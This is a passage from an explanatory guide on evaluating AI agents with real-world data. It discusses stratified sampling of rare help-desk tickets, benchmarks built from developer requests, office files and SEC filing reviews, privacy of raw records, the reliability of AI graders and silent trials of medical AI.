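A random sample is a poor way to study rare events. Suppose that 0.6% of tickets report a possible account break-in, the same prevalence as some of the requests in the Enron trial. A sample of 400 would contain two or three such tickets on average, and about one sample in eleven would contain none.

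To estimate recall with any confidence, the help desk might want 50 such tickets. The sample size that yields 50 on average is

50 / 0.006 ≈ 8,300.

Somebody would have to read all of them to find the 50, which would take nearly 140 hours at a minute each. The sample could still contain fewer than 40 by chance. To be 95% sure of at least 50, the help desk would need about 10,400 tickets. Even 50 positives would give only a rough estimate of recall. If the agent caught 40 of them, the interval around its 80% recall would extend about 11 points either way.

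*Stratified sampling* is cheaper. The help desk divides the tickets into groups, or strata, and draws more heavily from the groups where it expects rare cases. It then weights the results so that each group counts according to its true size:

overall success = Σ (N_h / N) × s_h,

where N_h is the number of tickets in group h, N is the total number, and s_h is the agent's success rate on the sample from that group.

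Suppose the inbox received 10,000 tickets in the period, and a broad keyword search flags 500 that might concern a break-in. The help desk draws 200 of those and 200 of the other 9,500. If the agent succeeds on 40% of the first sample and 62% of the second, its overall success rate is 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.62, or 61%. Pooling the 400 results would give 51%, because flagged tickets make up half the sample but only 5% of the inbox.

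If 50 of the flagged tickets are real break-in reports, the sample will contain about 20 of them instead of two or three, but the margin on the overall score will widen from 4.8 points either way to about 6.4. The estimated number of break-ins also depends heavily on the unflagged group, where each sampled ticket stands for 47.5, so finding a single report that the keywords missed would nearly double the estimate. An elusion test has the same weakness. The help desk could write extra break-in reports itself, but they would reflect the staff's idea of what such a report looks like.

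*Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) gives a small real example from software that decides which home-care workers to contact about a shift. A small model and the larger one it was meant to replace disagreed on 77 of 880 decisions, agreed on rejection in 235 and agreed on approval in 568. A professional scheduler reviewed all 77 disagreements, siding with the small model in 48 of them, along with 49 of the joint rejections and 66 of the joint approvals. To estimate error rates for the full 880, each reviewed joint rejection must be weighted by about 4.8 and each reviewed joint approval by about 8.6.

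### Three pipelines built on real work

Several teams have automated parts of this process, and each of the three below keeps something raw that most benchmarks remove.

| | Harvest | EnterpriseClawBench | FilingLoop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Developers' requests to a coding assistant | Employees' sessions with an office agent | US regulators' reviews of company filings |
| Starting material | Tens of thousands of code changes | 5,291 tasks | 412 rounds of review |
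| Tasks kept | 132 | 852 | 380 |
| What stays raw | The exact wording of the request | The employees' own files | The whole filing, with no list of its faults |
| What the builders filter out | Abandoned, ambiguous or untestable work, and longer conversations | Tasks with missing files, reliance on live websites or too little context | Reviews that ended without further comments, and demands they couldn't trace to evidence |

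In *REAP*, Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026) describe the pipeline behind Harvest, which uses requests from developers at Meta. They kept a request only if it was the only message in its conversation, the developer had merged the resulting change, and at least one test failed without the change and passed with it. They also dropped requests that mentioned the finished change by number, because an agent could have looked it up.

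Meta's search tools index only recent code, and its old compilers expire, so an agent couldn't work properly in the usual frozen copy of the code from the day of the request. Jha and colleagues instead remove the developer's change from today's code and have the agent start there. The agent sees the developer's original words, but the rest of the project has changed since then. The team regularly replaces tasks for which removing the change no longer works.

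Five models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the Harvest tasks. Jha and colleagues warn that the requests tested are probably cleaner and better specified than the assistant's usual traffic. An AI model decided which requests were testable. In a check of 100 requests, it rejected ten that people considered testable and accepted three that they didn't.

*EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang et al., 2026) starts from three months of work at an AI company with more than 100 employees, where staff uploaded files to an agent and asked for reports, spreadsheets, slides and web pages. The pipeline recovers the files, checks that the task can run without outside connections, and rewrites the conversation as a single request. It kept about one task in six. The files stay messy, and agents often failed to find the key information in large ones. But the rewriting removes the vague openings and later corrections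 that make up much of a real session.

On 120 tasks that people had checked, the best combination of model and agent software scored 0.663 out of 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 0.62 and 0.64 with three agent programs but only 0.458 with a fourth, which often blocked the model's actions or cut it off before it had saved a file. A test on raw inputs should therefore use the agent software that people will use at work.

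*FilingLoop* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) hides more of the finished work than the other two. When a company prepares to sell shares to the public, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) read its draft filing and send comments, and the company replies and revises the draft. *FilingLoop* gives one agent the role of the SEC reviewer and another the role of the company's lawyer. The agents see the filing and the earlier correspondence, but not the SEC's comments from the current round or anything that followed, so the reviewer has to find the problems without being asked about them.

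The SEC's comments in the 380 rounds contained 6,099 separate requirements. With the best set-up, the reviewer found the concerns behind 36.9% of them, and the lawyer met 75.8% of the requirements attached to those concerns. Multiplying the two rates gives the overall success rate:

0.369 × 0.758 = 0.28.

Of the requirements the agents failed to meet, 87.6% came from concerns they never found. A benchmark that supplied the SEC's comments would have tested only the second stage, where the agents did much better, though that may be partly because the concerns they found were easier to fix.

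FilingLoop has no case where the right response is to leave the filing alone. The archive contains 93 records of reviews that closed without further comments, but Zhang and colleagues excluded them because closing a review doesn't prove that the filing had no faults. The SEC's staff may also have overlooked faults in the remaining filings, and an agent that finds one gets no credit because it isn't in the answer key.

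### Private records and closed data

Raw inputs contain names, complaints, passwords and other people's private information. *Read and Ignore* points out that a test scenario built from live records is as sensitive as the records themselves, so it uses invented ones. Removing personal details helps but is hard to do completely. At Purdue, Barezi and colleagues masked another 4,557 values in tickets that had already been anonymised once, and they still consider the data unsafe to release.

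The help desk can instead run the test on its own computers and publish only the method, the counts and the scores. Purdue did this because its rules forbid sending ticket text to outside companies. It had fewer models to choose from because it had to host every one itself. Invented records avoid the restriction on sharing, but they contain only the kinds of clutter their writers thought to include.

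Closed data is also a problem because outsiders can't check the tasks or the grading. Neither Meta nor the company behind EnterpriseClawBench has released its tasks, but keeping them private makes it unlikely that models have trained on the answers. FilingLoop shows that some raw records are already public, though a model may have trained on the SEC's old comments.

Builders who can't release their data can still disclose the assumptions behind their test. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a short form for this, called a *BenchmarkCard*. Builders use it to record who wrote the examples, whether the examples contain all the information needed, whether the exchange is a single message or a conversation, whether the model makes the final decision, and what the score measures. Someone who plans to use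 the model then marks which answers hold in their own setting. For the 400 tickets, the builders would record that real users wrote the messages, that many messages lack necessary details, and that nobody tested whether users followed the advice.

Raman and colleagues have not tested whether these cards change anyone's decisions. Judging by their worked example, the form also has no question about discarded cases, so the help desk would have to add its own table of them.

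### Subjective grading and repeat runs

Whether a reply gives a user what they need is partly a matter of opinion, and people who run agents at work have mostly accepted this. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 74% of survey respondents relied on people to check the output and 52% used AI judges, often alongside human checks.

AI judges can be more reliable on text than on visual work. Zhong and colleagues compared their judge with human raters on 24 text outputs and 24 visual ones, such as slides. The correlation was 0.79 for text but −0.26 for visual work, so the judge was useless for ranking visual work in this small sample.

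The wording of a task can also cause grading errors. In an expert check of 58 verdicts by Meta's AI grader, 40 were correct, 13 were arguable and 5 were wrong. In all five, the grader failed an agent for omitting details that were in the human solution but not in the task description. Success criteria based on what the sender needs should reduce such errors. Many of these criteria leave little room for opinion, such as whether the agent sent a message, whom it passed the ticket to, and whether it linked the right fault.

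A paired comparison is also less sensitive to a strict or lenient grader, if the same grader marks both versions without knowing which is which. When Shahidi and colleagues switched to a grader from another company, scores moved by about 11.5 points but the agents' ranking stayed the same.

Tests on live work are harder to repeat than tests on a frozen sample. Jha and colleagues describe the choice at Meta. Giving different users different agents shows how people respond, but it takes weeks and can annoy them. Running a new agent in the background avoids annoying users, but its inputs change from one run to the next. A fixed benchmark gives quick, repeatable results but covers a narrower set of tasks. These methods work best in sequence, starting with the fixed benchmark.

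### Running the agent alongside live work

Raman and colleagues propose a sequence called *staged evaluation*, along with BenchmarkCards. The evaluators start with an ordinary benchmark and list how its assumptions differ from the intended use. They then collect a small sample of real inputs and test how much each difference in the material or the form of the conversation lowers the score. They wait until these drops are acceptably small before running the user experiments needed to test assumptions about what people do with the output.

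One example comes from a randomised trial in which members of the public used language models for medical advice. The models named the right condition 95% of the time when given doctors' complete case descriptions, 83% when given patients' descriptions, and 64% in a back-and-forth conversation. When people used the models and then gave their own answers, 34% of those answers were right.

Better test inputs could therefore have revealed 31 of the 61 lost points. The other 30 were lost between the model's answer and the user's, so testing the model alone would not reveal them. These figures come from a single study, and the 31 points would divide differently between wording and conversation if the changes were made in another order. The result gives the help desk a reason to check whether users can follow the agent's correct replies.

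Hospitals often run a *silent trial* between the frozen test and live use. The system runs on real cases as they arrive, but the staff don't see its output, so it can't affect care. A silent trial also tests whether the system gets its data in time and in a usable form, which a test on archived files cannot do. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found 75 such trials of medical AI in 16 countries.

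That was the main problem in a trial at a children's hospital in Toronto. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model built to predict from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. On archived images, it ranked a kidney that needed surgery above one that didn't 90% of the time. On new patients, the figure was 50%, no better than chance. The new patients were younger, but adjusting for age and for which kidney was imaged barely helped. The new images were also in a different file format. When Kwong and colleagues converted them to the original format, the figure recovered to about 85%, and a retrained version of the model reached 91% in a second silent trial.

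Most losses are smaller and harder to trace. Gallifant and colleagues' system for finding drug side effects had an F1 of 0.92 for detecting current side effects in archived notes. In a three-month silent trial on 884 new notes, its F1 was between 0.72 and 0.79, but that figure isn't directly comparable because it also covers other judgements. The scores for identifying whether the doctor blamed the drug for the side effect are more comparable, and there F1 fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 to 0.77. The team attributes the decline to changes in how doctors wrote their notes and in the mix of patients.

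The help desk could run its agent the same way for a term, hiding the drafts from both users and technicians. The test would then include every duplicate, automatic notice and vague complaint, without any reconstruction. If the help desk also saves each ticket with the record as it stood at that moment, it can rerun the test on the next model.

But users never see a silent agent's clarifying questions. The trial can measure how often the agent asks and whether its questions are sensible, but not what it would have done with the answers. Silent trials also take time. According to *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, silent trials of systems that predict when hospital patients will deteriorate lasted 4.4 months on average, and up to ten.

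Some faults appear only when people start to use the output. The clinic operator Penda Health used an AI tool that checks doctors' decisions during a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that observers who sat with clinicians using the tool found that many of the clinics' computer systems were too slow for the advice to arrive in time, a problem that earlier testing had missed.
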